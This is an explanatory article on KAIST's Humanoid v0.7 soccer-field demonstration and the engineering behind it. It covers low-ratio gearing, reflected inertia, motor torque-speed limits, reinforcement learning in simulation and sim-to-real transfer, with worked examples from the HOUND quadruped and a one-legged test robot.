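# The KAIST humanoid that ran, jumped and kicked a ball on a soccer field

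## What the robot did, and the ideas needed to follow it

The KAIST Humanoid v0.7 is a full-body humanoid robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in Daejeon, South Korea. Hae-Won Park's Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory built the robot and designed its motors, gears and controllers. In March and April 2026, news outlets reported on a video of the robot on a soccer field, where it sprints, changes direction, jumps and kicks a ball toward the goal. It also moonwalks, which online viewers liked best, according to Tech Edition's *South Korean humanoid robot showcases lifelike movement in new test video*. The robot is about five foot five (165 centimetres) tall and weighs about 165 pounds (75 kilograms), according to *Humanoid robot shows speed and real skill* (James-Rodil, 2026).

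The KAIST laboratory's *PUBLICATIONS* page lists no paper on v0.7, but two papers from 2025 describe a one-legged predecessor in detail. That machine is very simple, so it is a good place to learn the terms.

### Joints, motors and gears

Engineers count each independent direction in which a robot can move as one degree of freedom (DOF). A knee bends and straightens, so it has one. An ankle tips the foot up and down and also rolls it from side to side, so it has two. *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (Choe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot leg that the team built with only these three DOF. The team was then planning a two-legged robot with 13 DOF, six in each leg and one at the waist for twisting.

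An actuator is the unit that drives a joint. It combines an electric motor, a gearbox and the electronics that regulate the current. Its strength is measured as torque, or turning force, which is the force multiplied by its distance from the axis. Holding a one-kilogram weight at the end of a level, one-metre bar takes about 10 newton-metres of torque. The hopping leg's knee actuator has a peak torque of 320 newton-metres, enough to hold about 33 kilograms at the end of the same bar.

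Most of that torque comes from the gears. The knee has a gear ratio of 20:1, so the motor turns 20 times for each turn of the joint. Leaving friction aside, this multiplies torque by 20 and divides speed by 20, so the knee motor itself supplies only 16 newton-metres. Each ankle motor supplies 22 newton-metres, but its gear ratio is 8:1, which raises the torque to 176. In exchange, the ankle actuators can turn at 20 radians per second, or about three turns per second, which is twice as fast as the knee actuator.

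High gear ratios also add friction and make a joint very hard to turn from the outside. Park told Popular Science in April 2026 that if someone attached a linkage to such a joint and hit it with a hammer, "the gear teeth could shatter". A running robot's leg takes a similar blow when its foot strikes the ground. With a low ratio, the blow can push the joint and its motor backwards, which softens the impact. The motors in *HOPPY* (2021), a kit for teaching students about legged robots, have minimal gearing for this reason. Park's team cut the ratio to roughly a tenth of the conventional level and made the motor stronger to compensate, a design that engineers call quasi-direct drive.

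### Why running is harder than walking

A walking robot always has at least one foot on the ground, so if it starts to tip, it can push against the ground to correct itself. Running includes a flight phase, in which both feet are in the air and the robot has nothing to push against. The push at take-off has already set the path of the robot's centre of mass and its angular momentum (its total quantity of spin). The robot can still fold its limbs to rotate faster or stretch them to rotate more slowly, as a diver does, but it cannot undo a bad take-off before it lands. A hop that raises the body by 10 centimetres lasts less than three tenths of a second, which leaves very little time for these adjustments.

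Landing is then an impact. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the one-legged robot do front flips and estimated the load on its ankle from the motion of the joint. A substantial load reached the actuator within the first 10 milliseconds of contact, and one landing broke a gear. *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* (The Asia Business Daily, September 2025) gives a top speed of 3.25 metres per second for the laboratory's pair of legs. At that speed, a body travels about three centimetres in 10 milliseconds. A controller that reacts only after impact is therefore too late to prevent much of the load, so the foot has to arrive at a suitable angle, with the knee ready to bend.

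Kicking a ball is awkward in a different way, because one foot has to carry the whole body while the other leg swings, and the swing tends to turn the body in the opposite direction.

### How a robot learns to move

Park's laboratory trains its robots with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which an algorithm adjusts a controller to increase a numerical reward. The trained controller, called the policy, is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns sensor readings into joint commands. The network need not be large, and the one Kang and colleagues used for the flip has three hidden layers with 448 units in all.

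Each step of training begins with an observation. In the flip experiments, the policy received the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, the body's rate of rotation, the angles and speeds of the ankle motors, its two most recent commands, and a history of the joints' movement over the past 0.18 seconds. The history can reveal something a single position reading can't, that a joint is lagging behind its command, perhaps because the foot has met something.

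All of these readings concern the robot's own body. This kind of sensing, which uses no cameras, is called proprioception, and it also lets a person touch their nose in the dark. In its newsletter, KAIST (2025) described its humanoid as keeping its balance "even with its eyes closed". The hopping leg has no sensor that directly measures its speed, so a second small network estimates it from the other readings. Joint sensors also cannot locate a ball that the foot has not yet touched, so for the kick on the soccer field, either the robot had some other source of information or a person arranged for the ball and the foot to meet.

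The policy answers each observation with an action. On the hopping leg, the action is a set of target positions, and a simple formula converts each target into torque:

$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\dot{q}$$

Here $q^*$ is the joint's target position, $q$ is its actual position and $\dot{q}$ is its speed. The first term works like a spring with stiffness $K_p$ that pulls the joint toward its target. The second term resists fast movement, with strength $K_d$. The joint doesn't have to reach the target, and the policy can set the target further away to make the leg push harder against the ground.

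Next comes the reward, a score for what happened. When Choe and colleagues trained their robot to hop at a commanded speed, one of the main terms in the score was

$$r = \exp(-5 \times \text{error}^2)$$

where the error is the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity, in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1. An error of 0.2 earns 0.82, and an error of 0.5 earns only 0.29. If the command is to hop forward at 0.8 metres per second, a robot that stands still gets 0.04. Other terms lower the score for slipping feet, a tilted body, high torque and jerky commands. Without such terms, a policy may well find a way of moving that scores well in the simulator but would be rough on a real machine.

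Writing a good reward is hard because the algorithm optimises the formula, not the intention behind it. Kang and colleagues found that rewarding fast thigh rotation, a seemingly sensible way to get a flip, made the leg rapidly bend and straighten its knee without ever leaving the ground.

At first the policy's commands are little better than random, and the robot falls over. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with a forecast from another network, the critic. It then makes actions more likely if they did better than the forecast and less likely if they didn't. Both papers on the hopping leg use a common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The critic is used only in training, so its inputs can include values that are known exactly only in simulation, such as the body's true velocity.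 The policy also has to run on the real robot, so its inputs are limited to what the robot can sense or estimate.

### A year of practice in four hours

A real robot would take far too long to go through all those falls, and many of them would damage it, so Park's team trains in simulation. Park told Popular Science that about 400 simulated copies of the robot run at once, each falling and recovering under different conditions, and that their combined experience trains a single network. A powerful computer gets through about a year of practice this way in about four hours.

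The arithmetic is less extravagant than it sounds. A year has 8,760 hours. Divided among 400 copies, that is 21.9 hours of practice each, and to get through 21.9 hours in four, each copy has to run about 5.5 times faster than real time:

$$\frac{8{,}760 \text{ hours}}{400 \text{ copies} \times 4 \text{ hours}} \approx 5.5$$

So most of the gain comes from the number of copies, and comparatively little from running the simulation faster. This calculation assumes that the year is the total for all the copies together, though Park's account is unclear on this. If each copy went through a full year, the simulation would have to run 2,190 times faster than real time, and the total would be 400 years of practice. The first reading requires much less computing power and is probably right.

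Park also said that half a day of RL is enough to get a robot walking. At the same rate, 12 hours of computing would provide about three years of practice. Other developers describe their training in similar terms. *Hyundai Motor's soccer robot learns year of skills in 1 day* (Lee, 2026) covers the training of Atlas, a humanoid from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. These figures measure the amount of practice, not how well the robot moves afterwards, and a "year" in one simulator may not be equivalent to a year in another.

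### From the simulator to the real robot

A policy that works in simulation can still fail on the real robot because of differences between the two, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Most simulators represent joint friction poorly. Many also let a motor deliver the same maximum torque at any speed, but a real motor has less torque available as it spins faster, because its rotation generates a voltage that opposes the supply. A policy trained with the simpler model can come to depend on torque the real motor cannot produce. Differences in ground contact are a serious problem for running and jumping. Simulated impacts follow simplified rules, and Kang and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to rely on one very short, hard push against the ground. On the real robot, a slight timing error can make it miss that push, and the whole manoeuvre fails.

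Park's team works to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by adjusting both the robot and the simulator. Low gear ratios reduce friction, which brings the real joints closer to the simulated ones. The team also puts the measured torque limits of its motors into the simulator, so that the policy learns within them. The laboratory designed the motors itself, so it has detailed data on how they behave, a practical advantage over a group that buys its actuators.

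Some differences between the simulation and reality will remain however good the model is. The laboratory handles these with domain randomization, which means training in many slightly different simulated worlds so that the real one is more likely to fall among them. For the flip, Kang and colleagues varied the robot's mass by as much as 15 percent up or down at the start of each attempt. The real leg weighs 12.45 kilograms, so its simulated versions weighed between about 10.6 and 14.3 kilograms. The researchers also moved the centre of mass by up to three centimetres, changed the friction of the ground, and added errors of up to about three degrees to the joint readings. A policy that depends on one exact weight or a perfect sensor does badly in most of these worlds and earns less reward, so training shifts the policy away from that dependence.

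Transfer then means running the trained policy on the real robot, which often leads to another round of training. The Asia Business Daily's *Atlas Robot Masters the 'Ghost Rabona Kick'... Hyundai Motor Unveils Behind-the-Scenes Training* reports that most movements learned at Boston Dynamics run stably on the real Atlas at the first attempt, and that the researchers feed any errors back into the training. Failures can also come from the hardware. Park told Popular Science about junior researchers who spent days debugging code when the real fault was a loose screw or a broken solder joint.

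## 2002 to 2024: from slow, highly geared humanoids to fast, low-geared legs

KAIST's first humanoids moved far more slowly than v0.7. In 2002, Jun-Ho Oh's group introduced KHR-1, which had 21 DOF but no head or hands. Its successor, KHR-2, had both, with 41 DOF in total. It stood 120 centimetres tall and weighed 56 kilograms. *Design and Hardware Integration of Humanoid Robot Platform KHR-2* (Kim, Ill-Woo Park and Oh, 2004) gives its top walking speed as one kilometre per hour, about a fifth of an ordinary human pace. The third robot, HUBO, was five centimetres taller and a kilogram lighter. A KAIST doctoral dissertation, *Development of platform and dynamic walking control for biped humanoid robot* (2007), describes it as a stiffer version of KHR-2 with reworked joints.

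### Walking to a plan

The gearboxes in KHR-2's legs were harmonic drives, which fit a high gear ratio into a small space. A thin, flexible cup with teeth on its outside sits within a rigid ring with teeth on its inside. The motor turns an oval plug within the cup, and the plug presses the cup's teeth into the ring's teeth at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, one full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the gear ratio is 100:1.

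High gearing let small motors carry the robot. Even the knee, the most heavily loaded joint, needed only two 150-watt motors. The designers also wanted to get rid of backlash, the play between ordinary gear teeth. Half a degree of play in an ankle would let the head of a 120-centimetre robot drift by about a centimetre, a problem for a machine that balances by holding each joint at a precise angle.

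Those angles came from a standard walking pattern that Kim, Park and Oh (2006), in *Experimental Realization of Dynamic Walking of Biped Humanoid Robot KHR-2*, designed after observing how people walk. They divided the walking cycle into stages. As the robot walked, controllers used force sensors and a body-tilt sensor to correct the pattern. Some corrections came once per cycle and some in real time, while others relied on data from earlier experiments.

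The main guide to balance was the zero moment point (ZMP), the point on the ground about which the forces under the feet do not tend to tip the robot forwards, backwards or sideways. On flat ground it coincides with the centre of pressure, and KHR-2 measured it with force sensors at its ankles. The foot stays flat while the ZMP lies inside the edges of the sole, and starts to tip over an edge when the ZMP reaches it.

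For a robot whose body stays level and at a constant height, a short formula gives the position of the ZMP:

$$x_{\text{ZMP}} = x - \frac{h}{g}\,a$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $h$ is its height, $a$ is its forward acceleration and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If a robot's centre of mass is 60 centimetres up, directly above the middle of a foot 20 centimetres long, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared moves the ZMP back six centimetres, which is still under the sole. At 3 metres per second squared the formula gives 18 centimetres, which is behind the heel, so the robot would tip. The length of the foot therefore limits how hard the robot can accelerate. During the flight phase of running, the ground exerts no force on the feet, so the ZMP does not exist.

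KAIST's engineers got a later robot, HUBO2, to run. It was lighter and more powerful than HUBO, and it needed extra balance controllers, including one that adjusted the ankle of the swinging leg so that the foot didn't hit the ground at the wrong moment. Its top running speed was 3.24 kilometres per hour, according to *Online Balance Controllers for a Hopping and Running Humanoid Robot*. That is 0.9 metres per second, slower than most people walk. The pair of legs that Park's laboratory showed in 2025 is about 3.6 times as fast, at roughly 3.2 metres per second.

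The HUBO line had its best-known success in June 2015, when KAIST's DRC-HUBO won the DARPA Robotics Challenge without running and partly on wheels. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had set up this disaster-response contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and 23 teams entered the finals. Each robot carried its own power and had an hour to complete eight tasks over a deliberately poor connection to its operators, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). DRC-HUBO, 1.8 metres tall and 80 kilograms, finished all eight in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won $2 million, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. It stood up to walk or reach something high, and otherwise knelt and rolled on wheels on its knees, a position from which it was unlikely to fall, according to IEEE Spectrum. Hae-Won Park now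 leads the laboratory that built it, according to Popular Science.

### What high gearing costs a running robot

High gear ratios suit slow walking, because a robot that mostly stands or takes careful steps needs a lot of torque and very little speed. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. If engineers cut the gear ratio to a tenth and keep the same motor, it must produce ten times the torque to hold up the same load, and its windings give off a hundred times the heat. Wensing, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, accept that a robot carrying loads at a slow walk could use less energy with a higher ratio.

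Running changes the balance, mainly because of reflected inertia. This is the resistance to acceleration that the motor's spinning part, the rotor, adds at the joint:

$$I_{\text{reflected}} = N^2 \, I_{\text{rotor}}$$

Reflected inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio, $N$. The rotor has to accelerate $N$ times as fast as the joint, which takes $N$ times the torque at the motor, and the gearbox then multiplies that torque by $N$ at the joint. With the same rotor, cutting the gear ratio to a tenth cuts the reflected inertia to a hundredth.

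KAIST's published specifications for HOUND, the laboratory's four-legged robot, illustrate the size of the effect. The hip motor's rotor has an inertia of 0.00088 kilogram-square-metres, and the gear ratio is 4:1. The reflected inertia is the rotor's inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, 16, which gives about 0.014 kilogram-square-metres. This resists the swing of HOUND's 33-centimetre thigh as much as a 130-gram weight at the knee would. With a 40:1 gearbox on the same motor, the leg would have to swing the equivalent of 13 kilograms at the knee back and forth at every stride.

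It also makes landings harder. Wensing and colleagues model a leg striking the ground and calculate its effective mass, the mass that the ground in effect has to stop. With no reflected inertia, this is the mass of the leg alone. With unlimited reflected inertia the joints might as well be locked, and the whole robot hits the ground as one solid piece. Leaving out the robot's weight, the peak force is

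$$F = v\sqrt{k\,m_e}$$

where $v$ is the landing speed, $k$ is the stiffness of the contact and $m_e$ is the effective mass. The model's values roughly match the MIT Cheetah, a four-legged running robot, with a body of 32 kilograms and a leg of three. With an actuator inertia of 0.01, the effective mass is about four kilograms, and a landing at 1 metre per second produces a peak of about 2,000 newtons. A tenfold increase in the gear ratio raises the inertia to 1, the effective mass to 27 kilograms and the peak force to about 5,200 newtons. So a hundredfold increase in inertia makes the blow about 2.6 times as hard. That is much less than a hundredfold, but it comes at every step, and much of it passes through the gear teeth.

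A common remedy is to put a spring between the gearbox and the leg. The spring softens the impact but also delays the actuator's response. In the same model, the leg without a spring has a natural frequency of about 80 hertz, or 12.5 milliseconds per cycle. A spring as soft as the one in StarlETH, another four-legged robot, lowers this to 13.5 hertz, or 74 milliseconds per cycle. The MIT Cheetah's foot is on the ground for only about 60 milliseconds when it bounds at 6 metres per second, so a leg that soft could hardly adjust its push before the foot left the ground. Controllers can partly compensate for the spring, but only by working against it.

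Friction in a high-ratio gearbox also makes it hard to estimate the force at the foot from the motor's current. When a gearbox turns freely in both directions, the current is a fair measure of the torque at the joint, so a controller can regulate the push on the ground without a force sensor in the foot. KHR-2 needed force sensors at its ankles.

### The MIT Cheetah and quasi-direct drive

A motor with no gears would avoid all this. Wensing and colleagues calculated that one such motor for the MIT Cheetah would have been only five millimetres thick but 76.2 centimetres across, more than the length of the robot's legs. They instead used the widest motor that fitted into a 12.5-centimetre space, with a single set of gears at a ratio of 5.8:1. They chose that ratio partly because it was the highest they could get from one stage with standard gear teeth.

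With lower gearing, the motor itself had to produce more torque. Wensing and colleagues put the peak torque of MIT's custom motor at about 27 newton-metres per kilogram, three times that of the commercial motor in the first version of the Cheetah. They also placed the hip and knee motors together at the top of the leg, so the moving part of the leg weighed only 850 grams. In tests, the robot controlled the force on the ground during contacts as short as 85 milliseconds, with peaks above 450 newtons. The MIT team called this proprioceptive actuation, because the joint itself serves as the force sensor, but it is now more commonly called quasi-direct drive.

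The hundredfold reduction in reflected inertia holds only if the rotor stays the same, and a lower gear ratio usually requires a bigger one. Wensing and colleagues compared motors of equal mass but different widths. A motor twice as wide, and correspondingly shorter, produces twice the torque, so it needs only half the gear ratio, but its rotor has four times the inertia. Because reflected inertia scales with the square of the gear ratio, the two changes cancel, and with an ideal gearbox the wide motor would have no advantage. It is better in practice because real gearboxes have friction, mass and inertia, all of which tend to grow with the ratio. Park's team cut its gear ratio to about a tenth of the conventional level but also strengthened the motor, so the reflected inertia probably fell by much less than a hundredfold.

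The lowest possible gear ratio is not best for every machine. MIT's *Optimal Actuator Design* describes a range of options for a given mass, from a wide motor with a small gearbox to a narrow motor with a large one. It favours a minimal ratio for the Cheetah because the leg and the ground constantly push on each other.

Park worked on the Cheetah's control but did not co-write the actuator paper. His KAIST laboratory lists several papers with Sangbae Kim of MIT, from 2014 onwards, on making the robot bound at different speeds and jump over obstacles. In 2017, Park and Yanran Ding presented their own quasi-direct-drive leg. Park's *Model-based Design and Control of Dynamic Legged Robots* explains how they chose its gear ratio. A computer search looked for the ratio that gave the highest jump while keeping the landing force down and respecting the motor's limits on torque and speed. The result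 was 22.9:1, almost four times the Cheetah's ratio, so the term "quasi-direct drive" has no fixed numerical boundary. The leg needed more gearing because it weighed only 0.89 kilograms, and small motors produce little torque.

### HOUND

At KAIST, Park's team applied the approach to HOUND, a much heavier four-legged robot weighing 45 kilograms. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Design of KAIST HOUND, a Quadruped Robot Platform*, designed its gears for a running trot at 3 metres per second, again by computer search. This time they searched for the number of teeth on each gear. Using whole numbers of teeth limited the possible gear ratios, but it meant that a workshop could make any gearbox the search produced. The calculation also included heat in the motor controllers, which could otherwise have ended a fast run early.

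The hips have a gear ratio of 4:1 and the knees 119:15, or about 7.9:1. KAIST lists a maximum torque of 50 newton-metres. This appears to be the motor's torque before gearing, because it matches the motor's torque per ampere multiplied by its controller's 70-ampere rating. If so, the hip joint can produce about 200 newton-metres. As in the Cheetah, the knee motor is at the hip and drives the knee through a belt.

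HOUND reached its design speed of 3 metres per second with model predictive control, which uses a simplified mathematical model of the robot. Many times a second, the controller calculates the best pushes for the next short stretch of time, applies the first, and recalculates from the robot's new position. With this controller, HOUND also climbed a 22-degree slope, walked 3.2 kilometres and crossed an obstacle 35 centimetres high.

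The same robot later ran at more than twice that speed because of reinforcement learning, a lighter foot and a better model of its motors in the simulator.

### Why a fast motor runs out of torque

As a motor speeds up, the voltage it generates leaves less of the supply to drive current through the windings. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, express this limit as

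$$\left|\frac{R\,\tau}{K_t} + \frac{\omega}{K_v}\right| \le V_{\text{bus}}$$

$V_{\text{bus}}$ is the battery's supply voltage, $\tau$ is the motor's torque, $\omega$ is its speed, and $R$ is the resistance of its windings. The constants $K_t$ and $K_v$ give the torque per ampere and the speed per volt. The first term is the voltage needed to produce the torque, and the second is the voltage generated by the motion. The absolute value of their sum cannot exceed $V_{\text{bus}}$. A separate limit caps the torque at a peak value, beyond which the iron in the motor approaches magnetic saturation and extra current mostly turns into heat. The motor operating region is the set of torque and speed combinations that satisfy both limits.

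To illustrate the shape of this region with invented numbers, suppose a motor runs on 80 volts, has a peak torque of 40 newton-metres, and needs 0.8 volts for each newton-metre of torque plus 0.8 volts for each radian per second of speed. Its maximum driving torque in newton-metres is then 100 minus its speed in radians per second, or 40, whichever is smaller.

| Motor speed (radians per second) | Torque limit in a simple simulator (newton-metres) | Real limit when driving | Real limit when braking |
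|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 40 | 5 | 40 |

The simple simulator is accurate up to 60 radians per second. At 80, a policy trained in it might command 35 newton-metres, which the simulated motor would deliver in full. The real motor can produce only 20, so the leg pushes off with little more than half the expected force. During braking, the voltage from the motion helps to drive the current, so the motor can slow the leg down harder than it can speed it up.

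High gear ratios also hinder running because they make the motor spin faster for a given joint speed, and the motor loses torque at high speed. With the same invented motor, an 8:1 gearbox gives 320 newton-metres at the joint at a standstill, and a 4:1 gearbox gives 160. When the joint turns at 12 radians per second, the motor behind the 4:1 gearbox spins at 48 radians per second and still has its full torque, so the joint still gets 160 newton-metres. The motor behind the 8:1 gearbox has to spin at 96 radians per second, where it produces only four newton-metres, so the joint gets 32. With a 40:1 gearbox, the joint could never turn faster than 2.5 radians per second, however light the load.

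### Training HOUND within its limits

Shin and colleagues built the operating region into the simulator. Their policy sets joint targets 100 times a second, in the same way as the hopping leg's policy. The simulator converts the resulting joint torque and the joint's speed into motor torque and speed, reduces any torque outside the region to the nearest allowed value, and converts the result back to joint torque before moving the simulated leg.

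The translation takes some care because HOUND's hip and knee mechanisms share parts. When the hip turns, it carries part of the knee's gearbox with it. The knee motor's speed is the knee joint's speed times its gear ratio, plus the speed of the hip. The standard file format for describing robots can't represent this because it provides only a fixed limit on each joint. A knee motor may have much less torque available when the hip is swinging forward than when the hip is still.

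Training used 400 simulated robots and took about six hours on a single workstation. The maximum commanded speed rose gradually from 1.5 to 7 metres per second. Early on, the robot sometimes responded to a command far above its current speed by standing still, because trying to sprint and failing scored worse than not trying. The team therefore limited how abruptly the commands could change. The reward also favoured a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, because earlier policies had loaded one side of the robot more than the other, so that a single overloaded motor limited the whole robot's performance.

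The torque limit also affected what the policy learned to command. Once a motor reaches its limit, a larger command produces no extra torque. Commanding torque above the limit usually requires a sudden jump in the joint's target position, which the reward penalises, so training discourages it. The share of commands above the limit settled at a much lower level than in training without the limit.

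On a treadmill, HOUND ran at 6.5 metres per second, slightly faster than the 6.4 that MIT Cheetah 2 had reached. Shin and colleagues raised the speed in increments of 0.5 and counted each speed as a success if the robot kept up for ten seconds. At 7 metres per second it drifted backwards until its feet left the belt. They then repeated the test, reversing one design choice at a time. The top speed fell to 6.0 without the reward for trotting, 5.5 with the original, heavier foot, and 4.5 without the operating region in training.

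The policy trained without the operating region also reached 6.5 metres per second in simulation, with no sign that it would fall at 5 on the real robot. Below about 3 metres per second, even this policy stayed inside the operating region, which helps explain why builders of slower robots could leave the limit out.

*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) credits the motor model with a 44 percent gain in HOUND's speed, from 4.5 to 6.5. The test was too coarse for such an exact figure, because the true limits lay somewhere between 4.5 and 5 without the model and between 6.5 and 7 with it. The gain could be anywhere from 30 to 56 percent. Even 30 percent is a large gain for a change that needs no new hardware and only a few numbers from the motor's data sheet.

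HOUND was a little slower outdoors, reaching an estimated 5.9 metres per second on a polyurethane athletics track, based on its own sensors. Shin and colleagues suspect that the soft surface slowed it. It completed all nine of its 100-metre runs without a fall. One run took 19.87 seconds from a standing start, an average of just over 5 metres per second. Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a quadrupedal robot* dates the record to 26 October 2023. The robot also had to stop after the finish line, and a single policy handled the start, the sprint and the stop. A journal version of the study followed in 2024, and later work with HOUND on rough terrain appeared in 2026.

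### Faster robots since HOUND

The record lasted about a year and a half. In May 2025, White Rhino, a robot from Zhejiang University in China, ran the distance in 16.33 seconds (Ngo, 2025, *China's robot dog sets Guinness world record for 100m sprint*). Another Zhejiang robot, the 36.5-kilogram BlackPanther2, has since run 100 metres in 11.67 seconds. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gives that time, also reports speeds of 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors.

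Their method starts from the same idea as HOUND's but corrects the motor model. The voltage in such a motor has two components at right angles. Only one produces torque, and simpler models leave out the other. At high speed under load, this second component takes up a growing share of the available voltage. If it uses 60 percent, the torque-producing component can have at most 80 percent, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A model that leaves out the second component therefore overestimates the torque the motor can produce at high speed.

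In simulated tests with realistic motor limits, a policy trained without a torque-speed limit reached 11.0 metres per second. Training with a simple motor model raised this to 11.7, and training with the corrected model raised it to 12.4. These gains are much smaller than HOUND's, but the robots and training methods were different, and HOUND's comparison took place on a real treadmill, where other simulator errors also affect performance.

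BlackPanther2 also casts doubt on a rule that both the MIT Cheetah and HOUND followed, that a leg should be as light as possible. Trimming HOUND's foot cut the mass of its lower leg to 38 percent of the original and made the robot run faster. But Tao, Jin and colleagues point out that cheetahs and greyhounds have fairly heavy legs. In their calculations for a run at 10 metres per second, reversing the thigh's swing takes about 250 newton-metres at one point in the stride, 2.5 times the motor's peak torque. The motion of the other limbs, transmitted through the body, supplies much of the difference. This suggests that low inertia is a means to speed and can be traded against other goals. However, the analysis models a four-legged robot at three times the speed of KAIST's two-legged machine, so it is not a reason to put heavier feet on a humanoid.

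Park's laboratory has built a second HOUND. KAIST describes HOUND 2 as faster than the first and "capable of running faster than a human", but does not give a speed. HOUND 2's gear ratio is 6:1, higher than the first robot's at the hip and lower at the knee, so the laboratory has not simply kept reducing the gearing. The bigger change is that the laboratory designed and built the new robot's motors, motor drivers and gears itself, as it later did for its humanoid, whereas the first HOUND used commercial motor controllers.

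## Early 2025: a one-legged robot tests the motors, gears and training

Before building a biped, Park's laboratory built a single leg with a knee, an ankle and a flat foot. The leg has a dead weight at the top of the thigh instead of a hip, which brings the total to 12.45 kilograms. Choe and colleagues described the robot in May 2025 and won the award for best oral paper at that year's humanoid robotics conference in Seoul, according to KAIST's publication list.

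The leg was an intermediate step toward the planned 13-DOF biped, whose proportions came from an adult man 165 centimetres tall and weighing 75 kilograms. The robot's thigh weighs 7.6 kilograms, its calf 3.9 and its foot 1.0, compared with about 7.9, 3.6 and 1.1 for such a man. The thigh weights are close partly because the team could choose the dead weight. The robot's segments are also close to human length and add up to 84 centimetres, although Choe and colleagues give the total as 89 in one place.

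### Why one leg came before two

According to Popular Science, Park chose to start with the hardest case. The laboratory's four-legged robots could already walk, and he reasoned that a training method that could keep a robot upright on one leg should also work for two.

A one-legged robot is hard to balance. Its foot is only about 20 centimetres long and 10 wide, and the robot has no second foot to put down and no arms to swing against an unwanted rotation. Without a hip, it also has little control in the air over where its foot will land, so it has to set its direction at take-off by leaning and pushing with the knee and ankle.

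In other ways a single leg is easier, because it has no second leg to coordinate with and no hip joints to control. The laboratory had also already trained HOUND to stand up on its hind legs and run at 3.6 metres per second on a treadmill (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024, *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*). HOUND's feet touch the ground at small points, so it had to keep stepping to stay up.

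HOUND had already run on two legs, so the one-legged robot was mainly a hardware test. The team used it to try a new motor, a new gearbox and a flat foot under hard landings, with three actuators to build and repair instead of 13.

### The knee and ankle actuators

The knee actuator, the D151, has a gear ratio of 20:1, a peak torque of 320 newton-metres and a top speed of 10 radians per second. Two smaller D110A actuators move the ankle. Each has a gear ratio of 8:1, a peak torque of 176 newton-metres and a top speed of 20 radians per second.

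The torque figures look calculated rather than measured. The knee motor produces 0.32 newton-metres per ampere, so 50 amperes give 16 newton-metres, which the gears multiply to exactly 320. The same calculation for the ankle, 0.44 × 50 × 8, gives exactly 176. Neither figure allows for friction in the gears, so the joints probably receive somewhat less. The speeds apply at 67.2 volts, the voltage of the battery's 16 cells in series when fully charged. At a more typical 58 volts, the knee's top speed would be about 8.6 radians per second.

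Choe and colleagues also list the inertia of each rotor, as calculated by their design software. Multiplying by the square of the gear ratio gives the reflected inertia:

$$\text{knee: } 20^2 \times 0.000922 \approx 0.369 \text{ kg·m}^2$$

$$\text{ankle: } 8^2 \times 0.0002 = 0.0128 \text{ kg·m}^2$$

The ankle's value is close to that of HOUND's hip, 0.014. The knee's is 29 times the ankle's because its gear ratio is higher and its rotor has more than four times the inertia.

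If the calf's mass were spread evenly along its length, the calf and foot together would have an inertia of about 0.41 around the knee, so the rotor nearly doubles the resistance to a fast swing. A 100:1 gearbox on the same motor would add 9.2, more than 20 times the inertia of the calf and foot. Choe and colleagues call the knee quasi-direct drive, but they compromised by giving it more gearing than earlier robots of this type had, because a humanoid's knee has to produce a lot of torque in a small space.

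The team kept the moving parts light by mounting each actuator near the top of its segment. A bar linkage carries torque from the knee actuator to the joint. The two ankle actuators sit side by side in the calf. They tip the foot up or down when they push in the same direction and roll it to one side when they push in opposite directions.

### How the knee gearbox reaches 20:1

The ankle actuators use an ordinary planetary gearbox. A central gear, the sun, turns several planet gears, which roll around the inside of a toothed ring. A frame called the carrier holds the planets and turns as they circle the sun gear. If the ring stays still and the carrier drives the joint, the gear ratio is 1 + (ring teeth ÷ sun teeth).

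This arrangement would not have worked well for the knee. The largest ring gear that fitted inside the knee motor had 132 teeth. Reaching 20:1 with that ring would require a sun gear with about seven teeth, only four millimetres across. That would leave little room for the hole through its middle where the team wanted to run cables.

They used a 3K compound planetary gearbox instead. Each planet gear has two sets of teeth, one with 44 and one with 32, that turn as one piece. The 44-tooth set meshes with a 44-tooth sun gear and a fixed 132-tooth ring. The 32-tooth set meshes with a second ring, which has 120 teeth and rotates to drive the knee.

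The ratio follows from one turn of the carrier, which takes 1 + 132/44 = 4 turns of the sun. As the planets roll around the fixed ring, each spins backwards 132/44 = 3 times relative to the carrier. Their smaller sets of teeth turn the output ring backwards by 3 × 32/120 = 0.8 of a turn, also relative to the carrier. Since the carrier has moved forward a full turn, the output ring ends up 0.2 of a turn ahead. The carrier therefore turns five times for each turn of the knee, and the motor turns 4 × 5 = 20 times.

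Choe and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. If $S$ and $O$ are the numbers of teeth on the sun and the output ring, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are those in the larger and smaller sets on each planet, it simplifies to

$$G = \frac{2 P_1 O}{S\,(P_1 - P_2)} = \frac{2 \times 44 \times 120}{44 \times 12} = 20$$

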